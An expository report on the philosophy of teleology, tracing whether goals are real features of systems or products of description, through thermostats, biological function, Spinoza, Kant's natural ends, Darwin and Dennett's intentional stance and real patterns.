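# Mechanisms and goals: whether goals belong to systems or to our descriptions of them

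## What counts as a mechanism and what counts as a goal

People explain much of what happens around them by goals. The dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out, the salmon swims upstream to reach the place where it hatched, and the chess program gives up a knight to win a queen. This kind of explanation is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. Physics does without it, and the equations for the motion of a planet or a molecule contain no term for what it is trying to do. Dogs, salmon and computers are all made of molecules, and philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about whether goals belong to these systems or only to our way of describing them.

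A household thermostat set to 20 degrees can be described as a switch or as a device that keeps the room near 20. The switch is a strip made of two metals that bends as it cools, and at 19 degrees it closes a circuit that starts the heater. As the strip warms it bends back, and at 21 degrees it breaks the circuit. If somebody opens a window in January, anyone who knows how the switch works, how powerful the heater is and how fast the room loses heat can work out that the heater will run for a larger share of each hour and the temperature will keep moving between about 19 and 21. Someone who knows only that the device keeps the room near 20 will also expect the heater to work more and the temperature to stay about the same.

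A thermostat can be described by its mechanism, a metal strip that bends with temperature and opens or closes a switch, or by its goal, keeping the room at a set temperature. In the conditions for which people buy thermostats, both descriptions lead to the same predictions, so successful prediction alone cannot show that the device has a goal over and above its switch. The predictions differ if someone holds a candle under the strip. The switch then stays open while the room goes cold, which follows from the mechanical description but not from the goal description. However, the goal description also applies unchanged to a thermostat with an electronic sensor, for which the mechanical description is false.

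### Mechanisms

The switch description gives a mechanism. Philosophers of science have defined the word in many ways, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many of them now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. One earlier definition required a mechanism to perform a function. The minimal definition drops that requirement to include mechanisms that serve no end, such as the greenhouse effect. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, which radiates in the infrared, and certain gases absorb that radiation and keep heat in. This report uses "mechanism" in the minimal sense and describes mechanisms without reference to ends.

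On this definition, a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, and its boundaries depend on which phenomenon the investigator wants to explain. A thermostat's plastic cover is not part of the mechanism that regulates temperature, but it is part of the mechanism by which the device survives a knock. So we can't distinguish mechanisms from goals by saying that only goals depend on the describer. But once the investigator has chosen what to explain, whether the cover affects the room's temperature is a matter of fact, and people can get it wrong. Much of the dispute about goals is over whether they leave the describer more freedom than that.

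### Four senses of "goal"

Here, a goal is a state of affairs that someone takes a system's behaviour to be directed towards. A goal attribution describes or explains the behaviour by reference to that state. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) points out that scientists make such attributions in different senses. The biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wrote about purpose in nature in the mid to late twentieth century, would count an insect that flies towards a light as goal-directed. Students of animal cognition use the same sort of behaviour as an example of action that is not goal-directed. Neither group is mistaken about insects, because they mean different things by "goal-directed", a term with at least four uses that need to be kept apart.

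The least demanding notion of a goal is an end-state that a system tends to reach. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) adopt two marks of such a goal from earlier writers. Persistence means that the system returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity means that it can reach the end-state from many starting points. A bacterium in a food gradient often strays off course but still moves, on average, towards more food, wherever it entered the gradient. A thrown ball deflected by the wind does not return to its old path. Neither mark requires a mind, and the two may be too permissive. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl will settle at the bottom, but few people would call the bottom the marble's goal. Nagel added a further condition to exclude the marble.

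A biological function is different from a goal. On Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* sets out, Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function, because it is not why noses are there. Things can have functions without having goals. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. Wright's example was freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He argued that experiments with artificial light can show that the goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but he thought the function was to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha says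 the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he keeps Wright's distinction, since the plankton respond to light and probably benefit from something correlated with it.

Wanting is a mental state that represents an outcome and moves the animal to bring it about. McShea and Babcock give the example of someone who decides to clear the pinecones from the front yard, stops for a snack, answers a text message, and eventually clears them. He would rather be doing other things, so even this small intention is the net result of several competing wants. Wanting differs from tending towards an end-state because the mind can represent an outcome that never comes about. People can want something all their lives without getting it, and some do very little to get it.

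Lastly, a goal may be a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically and which a modeller treats a system as trying to maximise. For the thermostat, a modeller could write U(T) = −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature of the room. U is highest at 20 degrees, where it equals 0, and falls to −1 at 19 or 21 and to −25 at 15. Nothing in the device calculates U. Similarly, when evolutionary biologists treat an organism as an agent that maximises its fitness, they do not suppose that the organism calculates its fitness.

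By these standards, a thermostat tends towards an end-state, has a function (manufacturers make it so that people don't have to adjust the heater themselves), can be described well enough by a utility function, and almost certainly has no desires. Whether it has a goal therefore depends on which sense of "goal" is meant.

### Final causes and teleonomy

Aristotle counted what a thing is for among its causes, and later writers called this the final cause. He applied the idea mostly to living things, holding that animals have the parts they have because each kind's way of life gives it certain needs. He thought this was true without any designer, whereas Plato had placed the purposes in the mind of a divine craftsman. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes and others set out to explain the workings of the body by matter in motion alone. In that setting, a final cause seems to run backwards,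 as if a room's being warm at eight o'clock explained why the heating switch closed at ten to eight. The end may also never arrive. In a case Okasha mentions, a salmon swims for its native stream even though the stream has dried up, and a return that never happens cannot have caused the swimming.

Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, argue that the usual story that the new science then drove purposes out is partly a myth, which Robert Boyle did much to spread. Boyle detested Aristotle's philosophy, but he also believed that God had designed the mechanical universe, including its laws of motion, to suit His own ends. He thus placed purpose in the organism's maker rather than in the organism. Biologists mostly continued to place it in the organism. Around 1900 the embryologist Hans Driesch was still explaining development by an "entelechy", an organising factor over and above physics and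 chemistry. Darwin was delighted when the botanist Asa Gray praised him for bringing teleology back, though many people credit his theory with ending it.

By the 1950s, biologists were embarrassed by the association between goal-directedness and Aristotelian teleology. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues had for a time been willing to say that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. He thought this reluctance was confused, because one can describe a process as directed to an end without claiming that the end causes the process. He proposed calling goal-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognise goal-directedness without accepting Aristotelian teleology "as an efficient causal principle". Dresow and Love note that Aristotle had not claimed that ends produce processes, and had carefully distinguished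 final causes from productive ones. Biologists also used the new word in different ways. Mayr restricted it to processes controlled by a program, Jacques Monod extended it to all the activities of living and reproducing, and George Williams used it for a branch of study. But Pittendrigh had identified a real distinction between goal-directedness as something to explain and the goal as the explanation.

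The worry about backward causation has lost most of its force, for a different reason in each sense of "goal". A thermostat's switch closes because of the current temperature. A want is a present state of the animal, whatever the animal wants. On the evolutionary account, a trait's function explains the trait by what earlier copies of it did for earlier organisms, so the effects that explain it are all in the past. No one claims that a utility function causes anything. Showing that goals exist only in our descriptions therefore requires a better argument than the worry about backward causation.

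### Three claims that travel together

People tend to argue that physics can describe the whole system without mentioning a goal, so the goal must come from us. They explain this by saying that we evolved to see the world that way. These are three separate claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

The first claim is that a complete mechanistic description mentions no goals. The definition of "mechanism" above already excludes goals, so the only open question is whether such a description can be complete. Driesch would have said it cannot, since it would leave out the entelechy. McShea and Babcock raise a milder doubt. They argue that the machinery inside a sunflower contains no information about where the sun is, so an account of the parts alone cannot explain how the flower tracks it, and must be extended to include the field of light around the plant. This is a fair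 objection to accounts that look only inside the plant, but it adds light to the description, not a goal. Hardly any biologist now expects to find a cause like the entelechy, and the claim is probably true.

The absence of goals from a complete physical description of a system doesn't show that the describer supplies them. A list of every particle in a man's chest, with its position, its velocity and the forces on it, would not include the word "heart", but the man has a heart, and it was beating before anyone made the list. A similar list for a bank would not mention money. Money depends on the attitudes of the people who use it, not those of an outside observer, so a visiting anthropologist who took the local currency for ornaments would be wrong. A constellation would also be missing from a physicist's list, but it does depend on the observer. The bright stars of Orion are at very different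 distances from us, and they form a hunter only for someone who looks from about here and has hunters in mind. Of the three, only the constellation is observer-relative in the sense that matters here, which is that it holds only relative to some observer's interests, abilities or choice of description.

One may object that "heart" is already a purposive word, since we call a thing a heart partly for what it is supposed to do. Temperature is an example without this problem. No particle has a temperature, and the list of facts about the particles does not mention one, but the room is still cold. Even the "purely mechanical" account of the thermostat relied on temperature. The room's temperature is a fact about the room because what the particles are all doing determines it. It is an open question whether the mechanistic facts also determine goals, or whether two people could agree on every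 such fact, attribute different goals, and neither be mistaken. The absence of the word "goal" from physics does not settle this question. Babcock and McShea (2022), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, for instance, hold that a fully deterministic physics is consistent with real goal-directedness.

The remaining claim is that natural selection shaped human beings to describe things by their goals. Okasha cites psychological work that suggests an inbuilt tendency, present from early childhood, to see purpose where there is none, and he allows that it may have evolved because it helped our ancestors to survive. Even if it did, that would not settle whether goals are real, since selection presumably also helped shape our ability to spot ripe fruit, which exists. The tendency to see goals might have spread because goals are common and worth knowing about, which would suggest that they are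 real, or because seeing one by mistake does little harm, which would suggest that they are not. Equally, goals could belong only to our descriptions even if children learned the habit of attributing them from the people around them.

### Four readings of "construction"

Some writers who call goals a construction mean that goals are unreal, but others do not. According to Okasha, the ethologist David McFarland held that not even human behaviour is really goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed us with the delusion that it is. If McFarland was right, goal attributions are false, and science should try to get rid of them.

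On a gentler reading, goal attributions are useful fictions. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain this by saying that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha thinks the bee has no such desire, because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. The biologist knows this too, and uses the sentence as shorthand for an account of why the behaviour evolved. Instrumentalism generalises this attitude by treating goal attributions as tools for prediction that need not be true of anything in the system.

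According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleology, Immanuel Kant held that human beings inevitably understand living things as if they had purposes, and that this purposiveness is a product of our limited faculties. On his view, purposiveness therefore differs from a fiction, which we could give up with some inconvenience.

The last reading is that a goal attribution describes a real pattern in the behaviour that a list of the parts does not reveal. This idea is best known from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. On this reading the observer constructs the description, as a cartographer constructs a map, but the description can still be right or wrong. Okasha gives a biological case. Treating an organism as an agent that pursues survival and reproduction assumes that its traits all serve that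 end, and sometimes they do not. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep, so the climbing serves the parasite, while the ant's foraging still serves the ant. A biologist who insists on a single agent with a single goal will not understand the ant's behaviour. If talk of goals were only a manner of speaking, it is hard to see why it should work for the healthy ant and fail for the infected one.

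Okasha's verdict depends on the kind of case. He doubts that all the processes people have called goal-directed, from the growth of a tadpole to the writing of an article, have anything in common beyond the impression they make on us. He thinks some nonhuman animals probably do act on inner representations of what they want. He treats evolutionary biologists' talk of organisms' goals as a metaphor that captures a real pattern. So whether "construction" is a fair description of goals may depend on which sense of "goal" we have in mind.

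## Spinoza and Kant on purpose as a product of human judgement

The idea that people read purposes into nature is much older than the theory of evolution. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued for it in an appendix to the first part of his *Ethics* (1677), where he treated the purposes people find in nature as mistakes. About a century later, Immanuel Kant thought that people could not do without the idea of purpose, at least in living things, even though they could not prove that such purposes exist.

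### Spinoza's explanation of the mistake

Spinoza starts from what he expects everyone to grant, that people are born ignorant of the causes of things but want what is useful to them and know that they want it. A man who walks to the well knows that he wants water, but usually doesn't know what made him want it. So he thinks his actions begin with his aims, and when something happens around him he asks what it was for. He stops asking once he has an answer. If nobody can give him one, he considers what would have led him to do such a thing himself, and judges other natures by his own.

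Spinoza argues that the same habit leads people to believe in gods. They find eyes for seeing, teeth for chewing, plants and animals for food and a sun for light. They know that they did not make these things, so they conclude that somebody else made them for human use. They assume that the makers want thanks, as human benefactors do, so they worship them. Storms, earthquakes and diseases do not fit this picture, so people blame them on the gods' anger. Spinoza remarks that disasters strike the pious and the impious alike, and that people would rather count this among the things they do not understand than look for a new explanation.

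Spinoza's best-known example is a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. A believer in final causes says that the stone fell in order to kill him, because so many circumstances could hardly have come together by chance. If you reply that the wind was blowing and the man was walking that way, the believer asks why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was there. You can answer that the sea had become rough the day before and that a friend had invited him, but every answer allows another question, until you give up and take refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance". The believer has shown only that nobody can list all the causes, which is true of every stone that falls, including those that hit no one. It would be evidence of a purpose if the stone had changed course to follow the man.

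Spinoza's account of why people believe in final causes is a psychological hypothesis, of a kind that experimenters have since tested, and it does not refute final causes. He also gives two arguments against them. The first is that everything in nature happens by necessity, which he thinks he proved earlier in the book. The second is that a God who acted for an end would want something He lacked, and so would not be perfect. Someone who does not share Spinoza's theology can ignore the second argument. As for the first, a thermostat's switch also closes by necessity, and that does not settle whether the thermostat has a goal.

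Spinoza's argument also works better against some purposes than others. He lists eyes for seeing together with the sun for giving light, but the sun would shine even if nobody could use the light, whereas animals have eyes at least partly because eyes let them see. He does discuss the human body, and says that people take it for divine workmanship because they do not know its causes, but he did not know them either. He accepts that people have aims, and holds that those aims have causes. His argument depends on people having aims, since they could not imagine that the sun acts for an end unless they acted for ends themselves.

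### Kant's natural ends

Kant agreed with much of this. In the second half of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), he considers the snow that protects crops in cold countries, the reindeer that pull sledges, and the driftwood that the sea carries to treeless coasts. These all seem to be provided for the people of the far north, but Kant says we do not see why anybody has to live there. One thing's usefulness to another shows a purpose only if the other thing's existence is itself a purpose, and we cannot establish that by looking at nature.

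For Kant, a purpose is the product of a cause that works through an idea of its effect. A landlord builds a house because he has thought of the rent, so the idea of the rent helps to cause the house, which then brings in the rent. Someone who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of a seemingly uninhabited country will conclude that a person with the idea of a hexagon has been there, because the odds against the wind or the sea producing one are too great.

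Like the hexagon, a living thing does not seem to follow from the general laws of matter, but nobody drew it. Kant therefore introduces the idea of a natural end, or natural purpose, which he provisionally defines as a thing that is both cause and effect of itself. His example is a tree. It produces other trees of the same kind, so the kind keeps producing itself. It also produces itself as an individual, since it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own special material. Finally, its parts maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves but depends on them, and will die if it repeatedly loses them.

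Kant then states two conditions for a natural end. The first is that its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. This is also true of a watch, because nobody would make its wheels except for a watch. The second is that the parts must produce one another, which rules out the watch. One wheel moves another but does not make it, and a watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself or produce other watches. *Kant's Concept of Organism Revisited* (Huneman, 2017) calls the first condition the design criterion and the second the criterion of epigenesis, a term for the way an organism builds its own structure as it develops. A watch meets the first condition because of a watchmaker, but scientists find no maker for the tree. Kant concludes that the organisation of living things is, strictly speaking, unlike any kind of causality we know.

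### Two rules for enquiry

Kant describes an antinomy, a conflict between two principles that both seem well founded. The first is that we must judge all material things to be possible by mechanical laws alone, which for Kant means explaining a whole by its parts and their forces. The second is that we cannot judge some material things this way and must think of them as having purposes. If we turn these principles into claims about the things themselves, they become "mechanical laws alone can produce every material thing" and "mechanical laws alone cannot produce some material things". One of these claims must be false, and Kant thinks human reason can prove neither.

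Kant resolves the antinomy by distinguishing two kinds of principle. A constitutive principle is a claim about what objects are like, while a regulative principle is a rule for investigating them. For example, doctors in an emergency department may follow the rule of treating every chest pain as a heart attack until tests rule one out. A patient who turns out to have indigestion refutes the claim that every chest pain is a heart attack, but not the doctors' rule. Kant holds that both principles in the antinomy are regulative. In his view, we should look for mechanical causes as far as we can, because without them we have no real knowledge of nature, but when we study organisms we should also ask what the parts are for. An anatomist who assumes that a valve in a vein has a purpose may find that it stops blood from flowing back, and she still has to work out how it opens and closes.

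James Kreines points out in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck* that Kant seems to answer both "no" and "maybe" when he considers whether mechanism can explain living things, sometimes within a few lines. The two answers can be consistent, because Kant thinks that human beings will never find such an explanation but also that it would be presumptuous to say nature contains no hidden basis for one. He places the common source of mechanism and purpose in a reality beneath appearances, about which we can know nothing. This makes the two principles compatible but does not help anyone explain a particular organism.

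### Why the idea of purpose is not optional

In sections 75 to 77 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant separates rules that are merely useful from those we cannot do without. Looking for purposes in nature as a whole is useful because it may lead us to laws we would otherwise miss, but we could manage without it. We could not manage without looking for purposes in organisms, because we cannot even think of them as organised without thinking of them as produced intentionally.

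Kant finds the reason in human understanding, which works through general concepts and laws that leave the details of particular things open. In a passage on the bird, quoted in *Teleology and the Organism* (Gambarotto and Nahas, 2022), he observes that a purely mechanical nature could have formed itself in a thousand other ways. We also understand a whole by building it up from its parts. In an organism the parts seem to depend on the whole, but the whole cannot cause the parts before it exists. We can make sense of this only by supposing that an *idea* of the whole came first and guided the parts, as a plan guides a builder. Kant calls a cause that works through an idea of its effect a purpose. He can conceive of another kind of mind, which would grasp the whole at once and see the parts as following from it. Such a mind would not see the fit between the parts as accidental and would not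 need the idea of purpose. Kant does not say that any such mind exists, but he uses the possibility to show that the need for purposes may be ours alone.

On this account, purpose is relative to the observer but not a matter of choice. Humans have to use the idea of purpose to study grass but not to study sand. Since they bring the same understanding to both, the difference must depend at least partly on the grass.

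Kant's objection to Spinoza follows from this. Denying that nature has purposes makes a claim about things in themselves, and Kant thinks we are no more entitled to deny such purposes than to assert them. He also thinks that Spinoza fails to explain why some things look purposive and others do not. In Spinoza's system everything belongs to a single substance, so belonging to it cannot explain why a tree looks purposive and a puddle does not.

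Kant's position is hard to maintain. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg, quoted in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, objects that nobody can regard a thing as if it were designed without regarding it as actually designed. The doctors can treat a pain as a heart attack without believing that it is one, but that is because they can also think of it as indigestion. Kant says that we have no other way to think of the grass, so it is not clear what it would mean to withhold belief in its design.

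### Whether Darwin explained the blade of grass

In 1790, sixty-nine years before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Kant concluded that it was absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain how even a blade of grass arises from natural laws that no intention has ordered.

Suppose that some of the grass in a meadow takes up more silica from the soil than the rest, which makes its blades gritty, and that its seedlings inherit this trait. Grazing animals eat less of the gritty grass, so it leaves more seed, and after many generations most of the grass is gritty. The grass has become suited to living among grazing animals, though no one intended it. Kant thought that neither chance nor general mechanical laws could produce such a fit. But selection preserves the chance variations that help, so it can produce in many small steps a result that would be extremely improbable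 in one.

For this reason Gustavo Caponi (2012) agrees with the German biologist Ernst Haeckel that Darwin was the Newton of the blade of grass. Darwin explained why living things look arranged for ends without supposing that anyone had arranged them. Caponi adds that Kant could not have foreseen how Darwin would do this, because there was more to natural science than Kant or Newton had conceived. If Caponi is right, what Kant took to be a limit of the human mind was a limit of the science he knew.

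Cohen (2020), in *Kant on Evolution*, disagrees, although she thinks Kant could have accepted natural selection. In 1785 he had called the descent of all species from one original so monstrous that reason recoils from it. By 1790 he called it a "daring adventure of reason" and saw no contradiction in water animals gradually becoming land animals, only a lack of evidence that it had happened. He had no mechanical principle to explain how organisms came to fit their surroundings, so he supposed that the first members of each species had carried the seeds of all its later adaptations. Darwin supplied that principle, but Cohen argues that selection still explains a trait by its contribution to survival, and that survival is already a purposive idea. A true Newton of the blade of grass would be a physicist who treated grass like any other collection of molecules, and biology would then become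 a branch of physics.

Survival does not seem purposive in itself. A mountain can survive an ice age without aiming to, and anyone can count the gritty plants in a meadow without saying what the grit is for. Wright's analysis of function also refers only to the past. Cohen's case is stronger if we ask how biologists decide what to count. They have to know which matter belongs to one plant, and whether the plant has died or only changed. Huneman compares a normal chick with one too malformed to live. The laws of physics explain both equally well, so a biologist who calls one of them defective must have some idea of what a whole chick should be like. A defender of Darwin can reply that the biologist is only separating things that keep themselves going from things that do not, and that she can observe this difference without any idea of purpose.

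The two sides are partly arguing about different halves of Kant's definition. Darwin's theory of selection explains why an organism's parts suit the whole, such as why grass is gritty. It assumes organisms that already reproduce, so it does not explain how the parts produce and maintain one another, or how a seed grows into a blade of grass. Molecular biologists have since found mechanisms that explain much of this, which counts against Kant's claim that it could never be done. Kant could answer that they often found the mechanisms by first asking what a gene or a protein was for.

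Cohen thinks biologists still need purpose as a regulative idea, but Gambarotto and Nahas think they should take seriously the possibility that purposiveness is a real feature of organisms, not only a regulative idea. In their view, selection rules out intelligent design but not teleology. They credit Kant with seeing that the purposiveness of a tree, which grows, reproduces and maintains itself, differs in kind from that of a watch. But he modelled all purposes on intentions, so he could describe the tree only "as if" it were purposive. Friedrich Schelling had already concluded in 1797 that organisms appear purposive because they are. Gambarotto and Nahas admit that nobody has yet settled how to make this an acceptable scientific theory, though some current accounts try to do so by appealing to self-maintenance. Zammito (2006), in *Teleology Then and Now*, warns that Kant himself cannot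 be made into a naturalist, so anyone who takes this approach has to depart from him.

If a purpose has to involve an intention, a tree that nobody designed can have a purpose only in our way of judging it. If it is enough that the tree's parts produce one another, the purpose is in the tree itself. But then a physicist may fairly ask what the word "purpose" adds to that description of the parts.

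## Dennett's intentional stance and the reality of patterns

One answer to the physicist is that talking about a system's purposes makes its behavior easier to predict. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett worked on this answer for decades. He began by noting that people can often use a machine's goals to predict what it will do, even when nobody can work through its mechanism. He later argued that their success is evidence about the machine as well as about the people.

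### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, you would use the laws of nature and the machine's actual state to trace the effects of your own move through the circuits to its printed reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, when one fact is enough to make the prediction. For example, if the computer isn't plugged in, you can predict that nothing will happen when you type in your move.

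From the design stance, you ignore what the machine is made of and follow the instructions in its program. This takes less work, but you have to assume that every part does its job, so your prediction will be wrong if one fails. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their designers to predict in this way. Only the physical stance describes a mechanism without referring to purposes. The design stance already relies on them, since an engineer's diagram shows each part as having a task.

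To predict a chess computer's move from the intentional stance, you ask what the best move would be for a player who wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. If you have left your queen undefended, you expect the computer to take it. You don't need to know anything about the circuits or the program, but you do have to assume that the program is good and that nothing has broken. Your prediction may fail because the program has a weakness, because several moves are equally good, or because you are a worse player than the computer. Even a beginner who can't predict a strong program's moves can tell that he will probably lose.

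Dennett treated the choice between the stances as practical, not right or wrong in itself. The same person can take the intentional stance to play against the chess computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it, without contradicting himself. Dennett also dismissed doubts about whether the computer *really* had beliefs and desires. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and the prediction is the same whatever we call these states. Someone who objects to treating a machine this way can refuse to do so, but will then lose to it at chess.

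The intentional stance works on chess computers and mice but not on dice, so some difference between them must explain why, even though Dennett's view sounds like instrumentalism.

### Bar codes and bits

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains the difference by saying that the stance picks out patterns, and he offers a test of whether a pattern is real. The test depends on description length, which is the number of bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to specify some data in a given coding scheme. He printed six pictures, or frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so a clean frame shows five black squares with white gaps between them. He named this pattern "bar code". He then had a computer change some of the dots at random, very few in one frame and so many in another that nobody can see any squares.

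Suppose you want someone to redraw a frame exactly. You could send a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits whatever the frame shows. Or you could send the rule and its exceptions: "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few more". If the second message is shorter, the frame contains a pattern. Dennett took this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

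Dennett does not say how many bits the exceptions cost, so the figures here are this report's own calculation. The obvious method is to number the dots and send the number of each wrong one, which takes 10 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the nine exceptions cost 90 bits. If 10% are wrong, the ninety exceptions cost 900 bits, and the saving has disappeared. But this method is wasteful, because it also specifies an order for the exceptions, which doesn't matter. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a standard result that an ideal code spends about −log₂ *p* bits on something that has probability *p*. At 10% noise, it costs 3.32 bits to say that a dot is wrong and only 0.15 bits to say that it is right. The average cost per dot is the binary entropy of the noise rate:

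H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

Multiplying by 900 gives 422 bits, less than half the length of the bit map. The same calculation for other noise rates gives:

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on the bit map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule takes a few more bits, so at 50% noise the message is slightly longer than the bit map, and bar code is no longer a pattern in the data. Two of Dennett's frames have 25% noise, so bar code is still real in them, even though it saves less than a fifth of the bits.

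A general scheme for naming frames would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would have to be as long as the bit maps. Naming a frame F and sending only that letter is therefore not a general way to beat the other schemes.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If you rewrote one of the noisy frames as a string of hexadecimal digits, you would probably not see the pattern, but it would still be there. Expert chess players can take in and remember a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard because they don't know how to find the pattern in the real game, even though it is there for them too.

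Gładziejewski gives a smaller example that makes the same point, perhaps unintentionally. He compares three ways to describe the string 0110111001101110, scoring each by the length of its rule plus the number of digits it gets wrong. "Repeat 01 eight times" scores 2 + 10 = 12, "Repeat 01101111 twice" scores 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the whole string scores 16, so he prefers the second rule. But the string is 01101110 written twice. That rule scores 8, with no errors, and it was available whether or not anyone listed it. No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest description for every set of data. We can therefore show that a pattern is real by producing a shorter description, but if we fail to find one, we may have missed it.

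### From cells to a chess player

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life as an intermediate case between dot patterns and goals. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours and either on or off. Time passes in ticks. At the next tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. If three cells in a row are on and the rest are off, the two end cells go off, because each has only one neighbour on. The cells above and below the middle one come on, because each has three. The row becomes a column, and at the following tick it becomes a row again.

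This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, so anyone who applies it to every cell at every tick can predict the future perfectly. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, predicting 200 ticks this way takes two million applications of the rule. But suppose the only cells on are five that form a glider, a shape that reappears after four ticks one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who recognises the glider can say at once that after 200 ticks it will be 50 cells further along, provided it doesn't reach the edge. The cells themselves don't move but only go on and off, and Dennett asks whether we should say that gliders really move or only that there are moving patterns, and whether those patterns are real.

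Enthusiasts have named many other shapes, including an eater, which can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself. Predictions about gliders and eaters are riskier than predictions about cells, because stray debris can break either shape, but people can use these shapes as parts in designs. In principle they could build a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program, with streams of gliders for its tape. William Poundstone, whose book on the game Dennett follows, calculated that a version able to copy itself would cover about 10¹³ cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

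Such a machine could run a chess program. To predict one move, an observer who knew only Conway's rule would have to calculate the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who recognised the computer could ignore the gliders and follow its symbols and the steps of its program. Someone who also recognised that the program played chess could ignore the program's steps too, work out White's best move in her head, and translate it into the stream of gliders that would appear. Her prediction could be wrong, since the program might play badly or debris might wreck the machine mid-game.

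The Life world has a mechanistic description that mentions no goals and is undoubtedly complete. An observer who used only that description would predict every cell correctly forever, but might never notice that a game of chess was going on. Dennett thinks much the same is true of how we understand one another. If you throw a brick at a man, you can predict that he will duck, but nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

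### Jones, Brown and the price of accuracy

The same data often contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people who look at a noisy frame and bet on the next dot. Jones uses bar code and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a much more complicated rule and is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that his own pattern can't be an illusion, because he is getting rich by betting on it.

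Suppose Jones is wrong 30% of the time and Brown 5%, and both men bet a pound at even odds. Jones gains an average of 40 pence a bet and Brown gains 90. But if Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place three bets to his one, Jones makes an average of £1.20 in the time Brown makes 90 pence. The better pattern to use therefore depends on how much time the bettor has and how much a mistake will cost him. Scientists make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's to design a bridge. Dennett thinks we inherit many such choices through the evolution of our senses, and others through culture.

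The observer contributes something here, but less than with the constellation Orion. Jones can choose to use bar code, but his choice doesn't determine whether it will make him money. Anyone who bet by the same rule on a frame with 50% noise would do no better than chance, whatever his interests.

### Five views of belief

*Real Patterns* is mainly about beliefs, though its argument applies equally to desires and so to goals. Dennett compares his position with those of four other philosophers. He says all five agree that people predict one another well by ascribing beliefs and desires, but disagree about why this works.

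Jerry Fodor was the strongest realist of the five. He held that a belief is a structure in the brain, something like a sentence in an inner language, and that everyday psychology works because people who use it dimly detect these structures. His picture fits the way the computer printed the frames, which started with a perfect bar code and added noise. Dennett replies that a messy process can also produce a tidy pattern. He made another set of frames by scattering black dots most thickly around five centres, then repeatedly choosing three dots in a vertical line and giving them all the colour of the majority. The smudges sharpened into bars much like the originals, although no step specified an edge. Natural selection can also produce order without an inner statement of the rule, as when a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles that are not written down anywhere in the bird.

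Donald Davidson was a realist too, but like Dennett, he thought that statements about beliefs are indirect measurements of how the whole person is disposed to behave, and he did not look for separate beliefs in the brain. He compared two equally good accounts of someone's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett calls his own realism milder because he thinks two good accounts could disagree about what the person will do next, with no further fact to settle which is right.

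On Dennett's reading, Richard Rorty thought that the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders. Rorty might therefore say that we seem to predict one another well because we all encourage each other to think so. Dennett objects that the same could be said of astrologers, yet nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns they see, only by selling them.

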